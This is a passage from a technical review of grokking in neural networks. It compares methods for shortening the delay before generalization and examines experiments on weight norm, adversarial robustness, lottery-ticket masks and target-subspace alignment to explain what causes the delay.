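|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 360 | 0.01 | 0 | 310 |
| 0.01 | 360 | 0.01 | 0 | 3,100 |
| 0.01 | 360 | 0.001 | 0 | 4,250 |
| 0.01 | 200 | 0.01 | 0 | 510 |
| 0.01 | 360 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 3,900 |
| 0.01 | 360 | 0.01 | 0.001 | Never |

Making the signal ten times weaker makes the delay before generalization ten times longer. Making the reliable feature's initial contribution ten times smaller lengthens the delay by only about a third. Removing noise features shortens the delay but also makes the early fit to the training labels less complete.

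When the number of noise features is close to the number of examples, the model takes additional time to reach the target accuracy after learning the reliable feature. With more noise features than examples, the model can fit every label using noise alone, and test accuracy stays at chance.

In this example, weight decay slows the model down, the opposite of its effect on modular addition, and above about 0.00017 it stops the model from ever reaching 95%. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the product $uv$ has to approach 100, and weight decay penalizes this growth. Stronger decay therefore helps only if the solution that generalizes has small weights. Compressing a network's representations too strongly can similarly block generalization by removing something the solution needs.

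### Choosing a harder test set

A delay can also appear because of how the experimenter measures generalization. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (Leon, 2026) describes an analysis by Das and colleagues of a linear classifier whose weights quickly settle on a good direction, but whose bias term, which shifts the boundary, is slow to reach its final value. This usually makes little difference on ordinary test data, but if many test points lie close to the boundary, their predicted labels change only late in training, which delays the rise in test accuracy.

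*Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why* (Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk, 2024) tested networks on adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes chosen to cause mistakes. It generated them with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly changes the input in the direction that raises the loss. A ResNet18 image network, trained on CIFAR-10 photographs from standard starting weights, did well on ordinary test images early on, but its accuracy on adversarial images began to rise only after about 10,000 steps and almost caught up after 200,000. On MNIST, a network with starting weights eight times larger than usual showed a delay on both ordinary and adversarial images.

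Humayun and colleagues call this *delayed robustness* and consider it a form of grokking. A ReLU network divides its input space into regions in which it is linear. Humayun and colleagues found that, late in training, the borders between these regions move away from the training points and gather near the decision boundary. This makes the network smoother around the training points, which should make small changes to the input less harmful.

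The apparent robustness mostly comes from a weak attack. Van den Beemt, van Laarhoven and Loog (2026), in *Delayed Robustness Is Not Grokking*, reproduced the late rise and then tested the same networks with stronger attacks. The ResNet18 networks that had seemed robust kept almost no accuracy under these attacks. PGD needs an informative gradient, which long training can destroy through softmax collapse, the rounding problem described earlier. PGD then fails even though small changes to the input could still fool the network. Rescaling the outputs before computing the gradient restored most of PGD's strength.

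On MNIST, van den Beemt and colleagues could also prevent the late rise during training:

| Loss | Run with the late rise | Change that removed it |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | Adam with default settings | A larger constant in Adam's denominator, or AMSGrad |
| Cross-entropy | 32-bit numbers | 64-bit numbers |

AMSGrad is a version of Adam that uses the largest average squared gradient so far, which keeps the steps from growing when gradients become tiny. With default Adam, the loss became unstable and many neurons stopped responding to any training example. The linear regions around the training points also became sparser around the time the instability began, so their movement may be a symptom of unstable training rather than the cause of robustness.

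In ResNet18 with cross-entropy, 64-bit numbers only postponed the rise, because the outputs grew too large even for them. Some MNIST networks with unstable training also kept a little robustness against the stronger attacks, so the choice of attack doesn't fully explain the rise. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) still treats delayed robustness as a form of grokking. But a late rise under PGD alone is poor evidence of it, and tests on adversarial examples should include a stronger attack.

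### Preventing flat solutions

A solution is flat if small changes to the weights hardly raise the loss. Multiplying one layer's weights and dividing another's by the same number can change the measured flatness without changing the network's predictions, so researchers use a corrected measure called relative flatness. Leon, Han and colleagues (2025) found that relative flatness changes sharply when a network starts to generalize. When they prevented networks from reaching relatively flat solutions, generalization came later, and in some settings a delay appeared where there had been none.

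They also studied neural collapse, in which the activations of all examples in a class become nearly identical. It can appear while the network is still memorizing, and suppressing it didn't stop the network from generalizing. Flatness therefore seems more closely connected to generalization than neural collapse does. But penalizing flat solutions doesn't prove that reaching one ends the delay, because a penalty strong enough to keep a network away from them may also interfere with learning useful features.

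### Do provoked delays have the same cause?

Changing the output scale can lengthen or remove both provoked delays and those seen on modular arithmetic. In both cases, the time to generalize is also inversely proportional to weight decay over some range. That range spanned roughly two orders of magnitude in Liu and colleagues' experiments with a transformer on addition modulo 113.

The tasks differ in how much the network has to learn about its inputs. Liu and colleagues gradually replaced MNIST images with an artificial representation that made the classes trivial to separate, and found that this hardly changed the losses. Raw pixels are good enough for decent accuracy, so the network generalizes late only if someone enlarges its weights.

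In modular arithmetic, the delay appears at the standard initial weight scale. Liu and colleagues suggest that this scale suits the random starting embeddings but is too large once the embeddings are ordered. The later layers have to distinguish about $p^2$ pairs when the embeddings are random but only about $p$ sums when they are ordered, which takes smaller weights. This would explain why large weights matter in both cases even though only arithmetic requires a new representation. The explanation doesn't cover the networks that generalize while their weight norm rises.

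The transition from lazy training doesn't fully explain delayed generalization either. *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* calls it a sufficient but not necessary mechanism, because a transformer trained with AdamW on modular addition departed from its linear approximation early and still grokked. The delays in linear regression can't come from this transition, since the features there are fixed. In all these cases, the model can quickly fit its training data in a way that doesn't generalize, while a slower process produces the better solution. The slow process can be the decay of oversized weights, the growth of a weak signal or the search for new features.

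A method that shortens a deliberately provoked delay may therefore only undo what provoked it. Grokfast's apparent 22-fold speed-up on MNIST may be an example. A fair test on such a task needs a control run with normal starting weights and without the method. If that run generalizes just as soon, the method is no faster than starting with normal weights.

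## Comparing the methods under one protocol and choosing among them

Developers report most speed-ups for their own methods, each using their own network, task and baseline. Three papers from 2026 instead each compared several methods in the same set-up. GrokAlign did best in both comparisons that included it, and Grokfast gave no reliable gain in any of the three. In the third, ordinary weight decay provided most of the improvement.

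### Six methods on permutations

Jeong and colleagues tested six methods on the task from their batch-size experiment, the multiplication table of $S_5$ (the 120 permutations of five objects). The network had one hidden layer and trained on full batches with a weight decay of 1. For each method, they searched over settings and kept the setting with the most successful runs within 90,000 steps, breaking ties by the median grokking step.

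Two of the six methods are new here. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) computes the gradient at a nearby point where the loss is higher and applies it to the current weights, which favours flat solutions. Hessian-aware noise adds small random changes $\sigma u$ to the weights before computing the gradient, which on average penalizes the curvature of the loss:

$$\mathbb{E}\,[L(\theta+\sigma u)] \approx L(\theta) + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\operatorname{Tr}(H)$$

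Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. These are the results over three seeds:

| Method | Successful runs | Median grokking step | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 3 of 3 | 59,250 | 1 |
| GrokAlign | 3 of 3 | 4,250 | 13.9 |
| Hessian-aware noise | 3 of 3 | 21,500 | 2.8 |
| Embedding transfer, without the cost of the small network | 3 of 3 | 42,800 | 1.4 |
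| SAM | 3 of 3 | 60,500 | 0.98 |
| Grokfast | 3 of 3 | 77,500 | 0.76 |
| Muon | 0 of 3 | None within 90,000 | – |

Only the gains from GrokAlign and Hessian-aware noise are clearly larger than the variation between seeds. In a larger set of 20 plain runs, the grokking step ranged from 27,600 to 160,500. The medians for these two methods are below that range, while those for embedding transfer, SAM and Grokfast are well within it. The first ten plain runs had a median of 76,650, almost the same as Grokfast's 77,500, so it is unclear whether Grokfast slowed the network down.

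The baseline's weight decay was already strong, so methods that mainly act like weight decay could add little. But Jeong and colleagues tuned the six methods for this comparison and not the baseline. In separate sweeps over weight decay and gradient noise, networks with ordinary starting embeddings took between 45,700 and 137,600 steps, depending mostly on the weight decay. The best of these settings is nearly as fast as embedding transfer and doesn't require training a second network.

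Switching plain AdamW to mini-batches lowered the median to 19,300 steps (1,608 epochs), fewer steps than five of the six methods needed. GrokAlign, the best method in the table, needed only 4,250 steps, but each step used the whole training set, so it processed 2.6 times as many examples as plain mini-batch training. The comparison doesn't include GrokAlign with mini-batches, which might be faster still.

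### GrokAlign, Grokfast and ⊥Grad on four tasks

Walker and colleagues, who developed GrokAlign, ran the second comparison in May 2026. It appears in *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* and covers four tasks, one of them with two different losses. All the networks were fully connected. The table gives the mean number of epochs to grok, with the number of successful runs in brackets where it was below ten:

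| Task | Baseline | Grokfast | ⊥Grad | GrokAlign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR with 40,000 inputs | 148 | 148 | 59 (2) | 97 |
| Sparse parity, 40 bits | 2,000 | 1,629 (9) | 242 | 101 |
| MNIST, cross-entropy | 2,070 | 2,230 | 2,570 | 329 |
| MNIST, squared error | 7,630 | 7,300 (1) | None | 1,170 |
| Addition modulo 61 | 265 | 251 | None | 166 |

GrokAlign was the only method that helped on every task. None of Grokfast's small gains was statistically significant. ⊥Grad sped up grokking eightfold on parity but failed on most or all seeds in three of the other four rows.

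The two methods compared with GrokAlign probably had worse settings than it did. Walker and colleagues tried four combinations of settings for Grokfast on a single seed, then used $\alpha = 0.8$ and $\lambda_g = 0.1$ on every task, the same weak setting as in Grokfast's original MNIST experiment. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about how well Grokfast's filter works.

⊥Grad had no settings of its own, but it ran with the same weight decay as the other methods, which may explain its failures. On MNIST, ⊥Grad removes the part of the gradient that could shrink the enlarged starting weights, and a weight decay of 0.01 is too weak to shrink them in the available time. On addition, the weight decay was 1, and ⊥Grad also removes the part of the gradient that would counteract the decay, so the weights may have become too small. ⊥Grad worked well on modular addition without weight decay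 in the experiments by Prieto and colleagues. A fair test would tune the weight decay separately for each method.

GrokAlign's first place is more convincing because Jeong and colleagues, who didn't develop it, also ranked it first. However, both groups used fully connected networks, and in a transformer GrokAlign helped only when some of the weights were frozen.

### GeomDR, Grokfast and weight decay

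Kazanskii compared GeomDR with Grokfast and with five values of weight decay, on addition modulo 97 in a fully connected network. GeomDR took 7,000 steps on average and Grokfast 372,100, both with a weight decay of 0.1. The apparent speed-up of each depends on which plain run serves as the baseline:

| Weight decay of the baseline | Baseline's mean grokking step | Speed-up with GeomDR | Speed-up with Grokfast |
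|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None within 500,000 | More than 71 | More than 1.3 |
| 0.1 | 362,100 | 52 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 27,200 | 3.9 | 0.07 |

The last row tests Grokfast under unfavorable settings. The filter used $\alpha = 0.999$, which averages over about 1,000 steps and lies outside the range that Lee and colleagues recommend. Grokfast might also have done better with a weight decay of 1. Kazanskii describes it as an improvement over the baseline, but only the number of successful runs improved, from four to five out of five, and the mean was slightly worse.

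One slow run probably also accounts for most of the mean of 27,200 steps. Raising the weight decay from 0.1 to 1 with GeomDR already active brought no further gain, so their effects may partly overlap.

### Why the rankings change

Whether a method appears to speed up grokking can depend on the baseline. On $S_5$, Grokfast took 77,500 steps to generalize, which was slower than the baseline with weight decay. Plain training without weight decay never generalized within 100,000 steps, so compared with that baseline, Grokfast would count as a speed-up of at least 1.3.

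Tuning can also make a slow optimizer competitive. Plain SGD was the slow baseline in the experiments on egalitarian gradient descent. In *Dead-Direction Conditioners* (2026), a paper on modifying existing optimizers, a sweep over learning rate and weight decay brought SGD into the same range as AdamW and Muon on modular addition. SGD's best median was 800 steps to 90% accuracy, at a learning rate of 0.3 and a weight decay of 0.0025. The product of these two settings, 0.00075, is close to the 0.001 of a typical AdamW run, so the weights decay at a similar rate. At twice that weight decay, SGD succeeded only at the lower learning rates.

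Comparisons between architectures also depend on the training settings. Manir and Rupa first estimated that transformers took 2.18 times as long to grok as networks without attention, but the ratio fell to 1.11 after they corrected the transformer's learning rate and weight decay.

Gradient noise probably matters for Grokfast too, because with Adam the filter mainly affects weights with noisy gradients. Lee and colleagues used batches of 512, while Jeong and colleagues and Kazanskii used full batches, which remove the noise that comes from sampling examples. Gradient noise can't be the whole explanation, because Howe found a modest gain with full batches. In *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay*, Grokfast at its default settings sped up grokking in a one-layer transformer on all five seeds, by a median factor of 1.3, over a baseline with a weight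 decay of 1.

Rankings also depend on what causes the delay on a particular task. ⊥Grad's projection helps when the network scales up its outputs instead of learning, but it hinders training when the starting weights are too large and need to shrink. Muon's performance also varied by task. It was competitive with AdamW on modular addition but failed on $S_5$ at every setting that Jeong and colleagues tried.

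### Combinations that failed

One might hope to multiply two speed-ups by using both methods at once. In the two combinations with Grokfast that researchers have reported in these comparisons, the result was worse than with either method alone:

| Combination | Successful runs | Without Grokfast |
|---|---|---|
| Grokfast ($\lambda_g = 1$) and GeomDR | 0 of 5 | 10 of 10 |
| Grokfast ($\lambda_g = 2$) and contrastive grouping by the correct sum | 0 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
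| Grokfast ($\lambda_g = 0.2$) and the same grouping | 5 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

Kazanskii suggests, without testing this, that GeomDR and Grokfast together constrain the training too much. Howe attributes the failure with contrastive grouping to a badly chosen Grokfast strength. The usual strength suits the gradient of the ordinary loss, but here most of the gradient came from the contrastive penalty, so the filter amplified the penalty's effect on the representations. The partial recovery at $\lambda_g = 0.2$ supports this explanation.

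The weight norm may also help explain the result. Contrastive grouping alone raised it to about 121, and adding Grokfast raised it to about 140. Holding the norm at 45 had removed the stalls without Grokfast, so doing the same with the combination would be a natural test. Howe did not tune the two methods' settings jointly, so a better combination may exist.

These failures are a reason to add one method at a time and retune after each addition. A penalty changes the gradient that the next method uses, so settings that worked for each method alone may not work for the combination.

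### A procedure for choosing a method

The first step is to tune the plain network's weight decay, learning rate and batch size, using as many trial runs as the new method will get. The new method then needs its own search over weight decay, because its best value may differ from the plain network's. The best settings for each should be rerun on new seeds, since the top result among many settings is usually partly luck.

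The measures, including the accuracy threshold, the training limit and the treatment of failed runs, have to be fixed before the runs begin. Reporting both the step at which a run first crosses the threshold and the sustained grokking step guards against the reversals Wang found between speed and stability. Counting a failure as the full training limit, as Kazanskii does, makes the mean depend on an arbitrary limit. If nine runs take 10,000 steps and one fails, the mean is 59,000 with a limit of 500,000 steps but 29,000 with a limit of 200,000. The median is 10,000 in both cases. Jeong and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing the number of successes first and the median second.

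To reduce the effect of luck, one can run both versions from the same seeds and count how often the new method wins. If the method made no difference, each pair would be equally likely to go either way, and the probability that all $n$ pairs agree would be

$$2\left(\tfrac12\right)^n$$

If two methods perform equally well, the chance that every pair of runs favors the same one is 25% with three seeds, 6% with five and 3% with six. Six seeds are therefore the minimum for significance at the usual 5% level, and only if every pair agrees. More are needed when results vary widely. In Manir and Rupa's two-layer network, the first three seeds had an average delay of 26,000 steps, the fourth failed to generalize, and the fifth took 210,000 steps.

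Step counts then have to become total compute. With $N$ for the number of steps, $c$ for the compute per step and $H$ for the compute spent on any helper network, the real speed-up is

$$\frac{N_\text{base}\,c_\text{base}}{N_\text{method}\,c_\text{method} + H}$$

This changes several of the results above:

- GrokAlign's 13.9-fold speed-up on $S_5$ becomes about 11.6 if each step takes 20% longer, as in its developers' 2025 experiments.
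- SAM computes two gradients per step, so it was about half as fast as plain training.
- Embedding transfer saves compute only if training the small network takes less than 16,450 steps of the large one.
- GeomDR's 3.9-fold speed-up over tuned weight decay falls to about 1.5 when it uses all training examples, but rises again to about 3.5 when it uses a random quarter of them.

Searching for good settings also takes compute. The search is worthwhile if many later runs will use those settings, but for a single run it can easily take longer than waiting for the plain network to generalize.

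If the tuned baseline is still too slow, the best choice depends on what one knows about the task:

| What one knows | What to try first | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| More distinct examples are available | Add them to the training set | That they add evidence about the rule |
| The order of the inputs doesn't matter | Add a mirrored copy of each example | That no copy appears in the test set |
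| The starting weights are unusually large | Use the standard scale | Whether any delay remains |
| The weight norm at which a similar network generalized | Hold the norm near that value | Several nearby norms |
| A much smaller network can learn the task | Transfer its embedding | Time spent training the small network |
| A trained network exists for a closely related task | Copy its weights and rescale them | A run from scratch |
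| The solution is probably sparse or low-rank | An $\ell_1$ or nuclear norm penalty | The final error |
| Accuracy collapses after the network generalizes | Correct the rounding error in the loss and lower the learning rate | The sustained grokking step |
| None of these | GrokAlign in a fully connected network | Whether training accuracy stays high |

I put GrokAlign last because the other options are either simpler or use something specific about the task. For transformers, no general method has comparable support across these three studies, so I would put even more of the effort into tuning the ordinary settings.

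### Does the effort pay outside toy tasks?

A reliable way to speed up grokking is useful only if grokking produces a model worth having. Kaiyu He and colleagues tested this in *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (Findings of ACL, July 2026). They trained a transformer on two-hop questions like those described earlier. Several of its layers shared the same weights, so it could also use facts learned for the first hop in the second, where ordinary transformers usually fail.

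The data contained 40,000 made-up facts about 2,000 entities. The network was trained on every fact individually, but 5% of the facts were left out of the two-hop training questions, which combine two facts. The test measured whether the network could still use these facts to answer two-hop questions.

The model fitted the training data after about 100,000 steps. Over the next 200,000 steps, its middle layers began to contain the correct intermediate answer, such as "Michelle" for a question about the birth year of Barack's wife. Its final answers became reliable only after about a million steps.

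He and colleagues then added training questions that paired each held-out fact with an ordinary one, placing the held-out fact first in some questions and second in others. The network now answered the test questions after 300,000 steps, using the same intermediate answers. When they later taught both networks new facts, the one that had grokked was no better at using them. They conclude that long training may be necessary when examples of combined facts are scarce, but that with enough examples, training can stop once the network fits its training data.

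However, the second network had an easier problem because its training questions used the same facts as the test, leaving only new pairings of those facts to handle. The experiment therefore shows that more informative data can replace long training, but it does not show that long training achieves nothing. It also covers only one synthetic task and one type of transformer.

Neither network had fully learned the rule. They could often combine a new fact with an old one immediately if the new fact came first in the question. When it came second, they found the intermediate answer but not the final one. Learning to take that last step required either another long period of training or many more examples.

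On this evidence, speeding up grokking is most likely to be worthwhile when the task has an exact rule and more examples are hard to get. Ordinary training may have no delay to remove. ⊥Grad hardly changed accuracy on ImageNet, and radial suppression did not speed up the training of a small language model on Shakespeare.

A late rise in test accuracy can also be misleading. When He and colleagues added questions only for the second position, the accuracy curve looked like grokking, but the middle layers did not contain the correct intermediate answers. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* calls this "fake grokking". After further training on new facts, the network memorized them but could not combine them with old ones. The original test set did not reveal this failure, so anyone who wants a model to apply a rule to new material should test it on new material.

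## What the interventions show about the cause of the delay

Many unrelated changes make a network generalize sooner, so a speed-up alone is weak evidence about why an unmodified network generalizes late. The experiments with the best controls suggest that, on arithmetic tasks, the network has to find suitable features for its inputs, and that the weight norm strongly affects how long this takes.

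### From a speed-up to a cause

An intervention that shortens the delay shows only that some factor can affect it. That factor may not cause the delay in ordinary training, just as a lack of aspirin doesn't cause the headaches that aspirin relieves. If it does, it should also change before generalization in runs without the intervention, and that change should account for most of the delay.

Even the weaker conclusion needs controls, because most interventions change several things at once. Copying an embedding, for example, changes the features, the weight norm and the size of the outputs.

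| Control | Alternative explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Use the same starting weights, data and training history | One run was lucky |
| Make an equally large change in a random direction | Any disturbance of that size would help |
| Keep the weight norm fixed | The change worked by altering the norm |
| Reset the optimizer's running averages in every run | The averages no longer suited the changed weights |
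| Try several sizes of change | The effect appears only at one special setting |

When a network doesn't generalize after an intervention, the result also needs careful interpretation, because the run may have been too short or the intervention may have damaged something else.

### Holding the weight norm fixed

The weight norm often falls before test accuracy rises, but in 2025 Lyle and colleagues still described the causal relationship between the two as unclear. In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, Truong and colleagues tested it by controlling the norm directly. They trained a network without attention on 40% of the addition table modulo 59. Left alone, it generalized at a norm of about 54.6. In the other runs, they rescaled all the weights after every step, starting at a set point after memorization, to hold the norm at a chosen value. These are the median steps to 90% test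 accuracy over 16 seeds:

| Held norm | Relative to 54.6 | Learning rate 0.001 | Learning rate 0.008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46.4 | 0.85 | 1,492 | 587 |
| 54.6 | 1.00 | 4,077 | 1,256 |
| 62.8 | 1.15 | 13,426 | 8,007 |
| 71.0 | 1.30 | 27,925 | 16,893 |

The network generalized at all four norms, so it doesn't need to reach a particular one. But the norm had a large effect on the time. With $\rho$ for the held norm divided by 54.6, the grokking step grew roughly as

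$$T_\text{grok} \propto e^{7.6\rho}$$

for $\rho$ between 0.85 and 1.25. Raising the norm by a tenth of its natural value therefore about doubled the time. The rescaling itself wasn't responsible, because runs held at the natural norm took about as long as untouched ones.

These results limit the norm-separation law that Truong and colleagues proposed earlier, in which the delay is the time weight decay needs to shrink the weights. A network whose weight norm was held at 54.6 still took about 4,000 steps to generalize, even though its weights did not have to shrink any further. Something else must happen during that time, and a large norm slows it down.

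The effective learning rate, which Lyle and colleagues proposed as the driving factor, can't explain the whole effect either. Raising the norm from 46.4 to 71.0 lowered the ratio of learning rate to norm by only about a third but made generalization 19 times slower. Raising the learning rate eightfold made generalization only 1.7 to 3.2 times faster.

A single change to the weight norm had little effect on when grokking occurred. When Truong and colleagues rescaled the weights at one step and then let training continue, the grokking step stayed within about 15% of its usual value, because the norm soon returned to its usual course. Starting with smaller weights didn't help either, for the same reason.

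Holding the norm low may be just another form of strong regularization. Ordinary runs with weight decays from 1 to 8 had the same relationship between norm and speed, and Truong and colleagues don't claim a separate effect at low norms. They argue that the slow runs at high norms are different, because no weight decay would keep a network at a norm of 63 or more. But they included no weight decay below 1 in this comparison, and elsewhere in the paper, networks with a weight decay of 0.3 generalize at a norm of about 63. The slow runs may therefore resemble ordinary training with weak decay, as Truong and colleagues report for sparse parity.

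The effect also depends on the architecture. In a one-layer attention network without layer normalization, the median grokking step rose from 718 to 6,608 to 73,966 as the relative norm rose from 0.85 to 1 to 1.15. With layer normalization, holding any one group of weights at a different norm changed the timing by at most a factor of about two.

### Does the norm have to fall?

In *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay*, Truong and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 97 until they had memorized the training data, then either froze the weight norm or removed weight decay. None of these six runs generalized within 30,000 steps, whereas all three ordinary runs generalized after roughly 2,000 to 4,000. Truong and colleagues conclude that the norm has to fall for the network to generalize.

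The later experiments weaken that conclusion. The attention network held only 15% above its natural norm would also have looked permanently stuck at step 30,000, but it generalized near step 74,000. The frozen transformers had a norm near 109, more than twice the norm at which ordinary ones generalize, so they might have generalized with much more training.

Freezing the norm also limited how far the weights turned. In ordinary runs, the weights had turned about 47 degrees from their direction at memorization by the time the network generalized, while in the stuck runs they turned only 10 to 13 degrees. Since a long weight vector turns more slowly, this experiment can't separate the effect of a large norm from that of slow turning.

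*What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?* (2026) finds that, with cross-entropy loss, most of the delay caused by a larger weight norm comes from the larger outputs it produces. The experiment divides the logits by a constant, called a temperature, before the softmax, which changes the scale of the outputs without changing the weight norm. The finding would also explain the weak effect with layer normalization, which largely disconnects the size of the weights from the size of the outputs.

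### Equal norms, different speeds

A network's structure can matter even when the starting norm is the same. Minegishi, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2023), in *Bridging Lottery Ticket and Grokking*, drew on the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that a large random network contains a small subnetwork that trains well on its own. They looked for such a subnetwork in three steps:

1. Train a network on addition modulo 67 until it generalizes.
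2. Delete the 60% of its weights closest to zero. The record of which weights remain is called a mask.
3. Return the remaining weights to their original starting values and train again.

The masked network generalized at almost the same time as the original memorized its training data. Its starting norm was smaller than the original's, so Minegishi and colleagues also scaled down the starting weights of two full networks, one to match the masked network's ordinary norm and the other to match its $\ell_1$ norm. Both generalized much later than the masked network. Networks with the same number of weights deleted by other pruning methods did no better than the original. Masks taken before the original had fully generalized did not produce full generalization.

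The comparison rules out the starting norm as the explanation, but not the norm during training. Truong and colleagues found that a lower starting norm soon loses its effect, so there was little reason to expect the scaled-down networks to grok faster. A stricter test would keep the masked and full networks at the same norm throughout training.

The mask also contains information from a network that has already solved the task. Minegishi and colleagues found that masked networks developed periodic weights, which the Fourier solution uses, much sooner than the original network did. Like the Fourier embedding that Xu and colleagues tested, the mask shows that the right structure is enough to remove most of the delay, but it doesn't show that the delay in ordinary training is the time a network takes to develop such a mask.

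In another experiment, they took a network that had only memorized, kept its weights fixed, and used the training data to learn which ones to switch off. Test accuracy rose to 92% after 2,000 epochs, so the memorizing network already contained a subnetwork that mostly generalized. Ordinary training with weight decay, starting from the same network, reached 95% after 1,000 epochs and 100% after 1,400. Switching weights off also lowers the norm of those still in use, so this experiment doesn't separate the effect of structure from that of norm either.

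### Unequal gradients, lazy training and rounding errors

Other explanations make predictions that earlier experiments have partly tested:

| Explanation | Prediction | Result that fits | Result that conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful directions have small gradients | Equalizing the updates removes the delay | Egalitarian gradient descent needs far fewer steps than plain SGD | With tuned learning rates, AdamW reached 95% slightly before Muon |
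| The network stays in lazy training | Smaller outputs shorten the delay | Scaling the outputs down almost removed it | A transformer left lazy training early and still generalized late |
| Rounding errors stop learning | More accurate arithmetic restores generalization | It did so in networks without weight decay | A delay remains with StableMax |

*On the Convergence Behavior of Preconditioned Gradient Descent* (2026) reviews a frequency-based version of the gradient explanation, in which networks tend to learn smooth, low-frequency patterns first and generalize once they learn the higher frequencies that the test data require. If so, speeding up the slow directions should make networks generalize sooner. Egalitarian gradient descent doesn't test this prediction cleanly, because it also takes much longer steps.

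The lazy-training explanation can accommodate the effect of weight decay. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) describes weight decay as triggering or speeding up the change to feature learning, because the change tends to come later and less sharply without it. However, *Two Speeds of Learning* finds that the internal features improve slowly throughout training, while the output layer remains biased toward the training examples until the features are good enough, so there may be no distinct switch to feature learning.

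*Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias* (2026) argues that this account doesn't explain why some networks find useful structure quickly and others only after a delay. Knowing that a network's features have started to change is of limited help without knowing which features the network needs.

The rounding errors that Prieto and colleagues identified explain how learning can stop, but not why it is slow beforehand. Barron and colleagues tested a partial correction that forces the gradients of all the logits to sum to zero. It removed the sudden spikes in training, but when the correct class's computed gradient had vanished, it restored only a fraction of that gradient, equal to one divided by the number of classes. Test accuracy fell below 50% with very small values of Adam's constant $\epsilon$, so stable training is not enough for generalization.

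### Computing the features before training

Before training a network, Jeong and colleagues worked out which features it would need. The network's main task was to compose permutations of five objects. The network receives each of the 120 permutations as an unrelated symbol, so each coordinate of its embedding amounts to a list of 120 numbers, one per permutation.

One useful list contains a 1 for every permutation that moves object 2 to place 4, and a 0 for all the others. There are 25 such lists, one for each combination of an object and a place. Together they identify every permutation, and they make composition simple. If $M_{ij}$ is 1 when a permutation moves the object in place $i$ to place $j$, then

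$$M_{ij}^{\text{both}} = \sum_{k=1}^5 M_{ik}^{\text{first}}\,M_{kj}^{\text{second}}$$

For example, if the first permutation moves an object from place 2 to place 4 and the second moves whatever is in place 4 to place 1, together they move the object from place 2 to place 1. Leaving out some of the lists would remove terms from this sum.

Subtracting the average from each list leaves only $(5-1)^2 = 16$ of the 25 lists independent, because the entries for each object and for each place now add up to zero. All sums of multiples of these 16 lists form the *target subspace*, which occupies 16 of the 120 possible dimensions. For modular addition, the corresponding subspace consists of combinations of the cosine and sine of a single frequency.

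Jeong and colleagues derived this subspace from the multiplication table alone. They required that it distinguish all the permutations, contain the complete set of features, and stay the same under relabellings that leave the task unchanged. Only one other subspace of the same size meets these requirements. It contains the same lists with the signs reversed for odd permutations (those made from an odd number of swaps).

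They then restricted both the embeddings and the output weights to the target subspace. The median grokking step fell from 64,050 to 150, and the network generalized before it had fitted its training data at step 220. Other subspaces served as controls:

| Subspace | Dimensions | Best test accuracy | Median grokking step |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 120 | 100% | 64,050 |
| Target subspace | 16 | 100% | 150 |
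| Random subspace | 16 | 0.8% | None |
| Strongest directions of a trained network | 16 | 96.9% | 3,000 |
| Half of the target subspace | 8 | 23.4% | None |

The gain doesn't come from having fewer dimensions, since a network restricted to a random subspace of the same size couldn't fit its training data. It doesn't come from weight decay either, since without weight decay the restricted network generalized at step 200, while the unrestricted one still hadn't by step 100,000. When Jeong and colleagues started a network in the subspace but let it leave during training, it generalized in 240 to 270 steps.

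This restriction builds much of the solution into the network, so the 427-fold speed-up doesn't by itself show what an ordinary network does during the delay. Jeong and colleagues use the method as a diagnostic tool and don't propose it as a way to speed up training.

### Starting closer to the target

A graded version of the experiment is more informative. Jeong and colleagues define the *alignment* $\alpha$ as the share of the embeddings' squared norm that lies in the target subspace. Random embeddings have an alignment of about $16/120 = 0.133$. The researchers rotated the starting embeddings, without changing their norms, to create 13 levels of alignment between 0.14 and 0.995.

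The grokking step $\tau$ fell along the curve

$$\tau = t_0 + C\,\alpha_0^{-p}$$

where $\alpha_0$ is the starting alignment. A fit to the rotated runs gave $t_0 = 447$, $C = 107$ and $p = 3.16$. Doubling the alignment from its chance level of 0.133 lowers the predicted grokking step from about 63,000 to 7,400. Rotating the embeddings toward random subspaces of the same size had no clear effect at any level.

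The formula follows if alignment speeds up its own growth:

$$\frac{d\alpha}{dt} = \gamma\,\alpha^{1+p} \qquad\Rightarrow\qquad \alpha_0^{-p} - \alpha(t)^{-p} = p\,\gamma\,t$$

If the network generalizes a fixed time after $\alpha$ reaches some threshold, solving for that time gives the curve above, with $C = 1/(p\gamma)$. But Jeong and colleagues assume this growth law rather than deriving it from the optimizer. The measured alignment doesn't always rise steadily, and the fitted exponent ranged from 3.16 to 4.18 across fits and choices of training data.

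The curve, fitted only to rotated runs, predicted the grokking step of ordinary runs with an error of 1.4%. This prediction hardly goes beyond the fitted data, because the lowest rotated level, 0.14, is almost the same as the 0.133 of ordinary runs. The close match is also partly luck, because the median of the ordinary runs depends heavily on which seeds it includes.

Starting alignment also does not explain the differences in speed between ordinary runs. Random embeddings all start with an alignment close to 0.133, yet the slowest run took almost six times as long as the fastest.

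### Rotating the embeddings during training

Placing a network near the solution before training might skip the usual process altogether. Jeong and colleagues therefore paused ordinary runs at step 5,000, well after memorization, rotated the embeddings and resumed training. All the rotations kept the norms fixed. Resuming without a rotation reproduced the original run exactly. The table shows the median speed-up over the same run without a rotation:

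| Rotation at step 5,000 | Optimizer state kept (20 seeds) | Optimizer state reset (5 seeds) |
|---|---|---|
| Toward the target subspace, to an alignment of 0.7 | 2.40 | 2.25 |
| Toward a random subspace, by the same angle | 1.10 | 1.08 |
| Toward a random subspace, with the same rise in alignment to it | 1.13 | 1.11 |
| Away from the target subspace, to an alignment of 0.05 | 0.95 | 1.03 |

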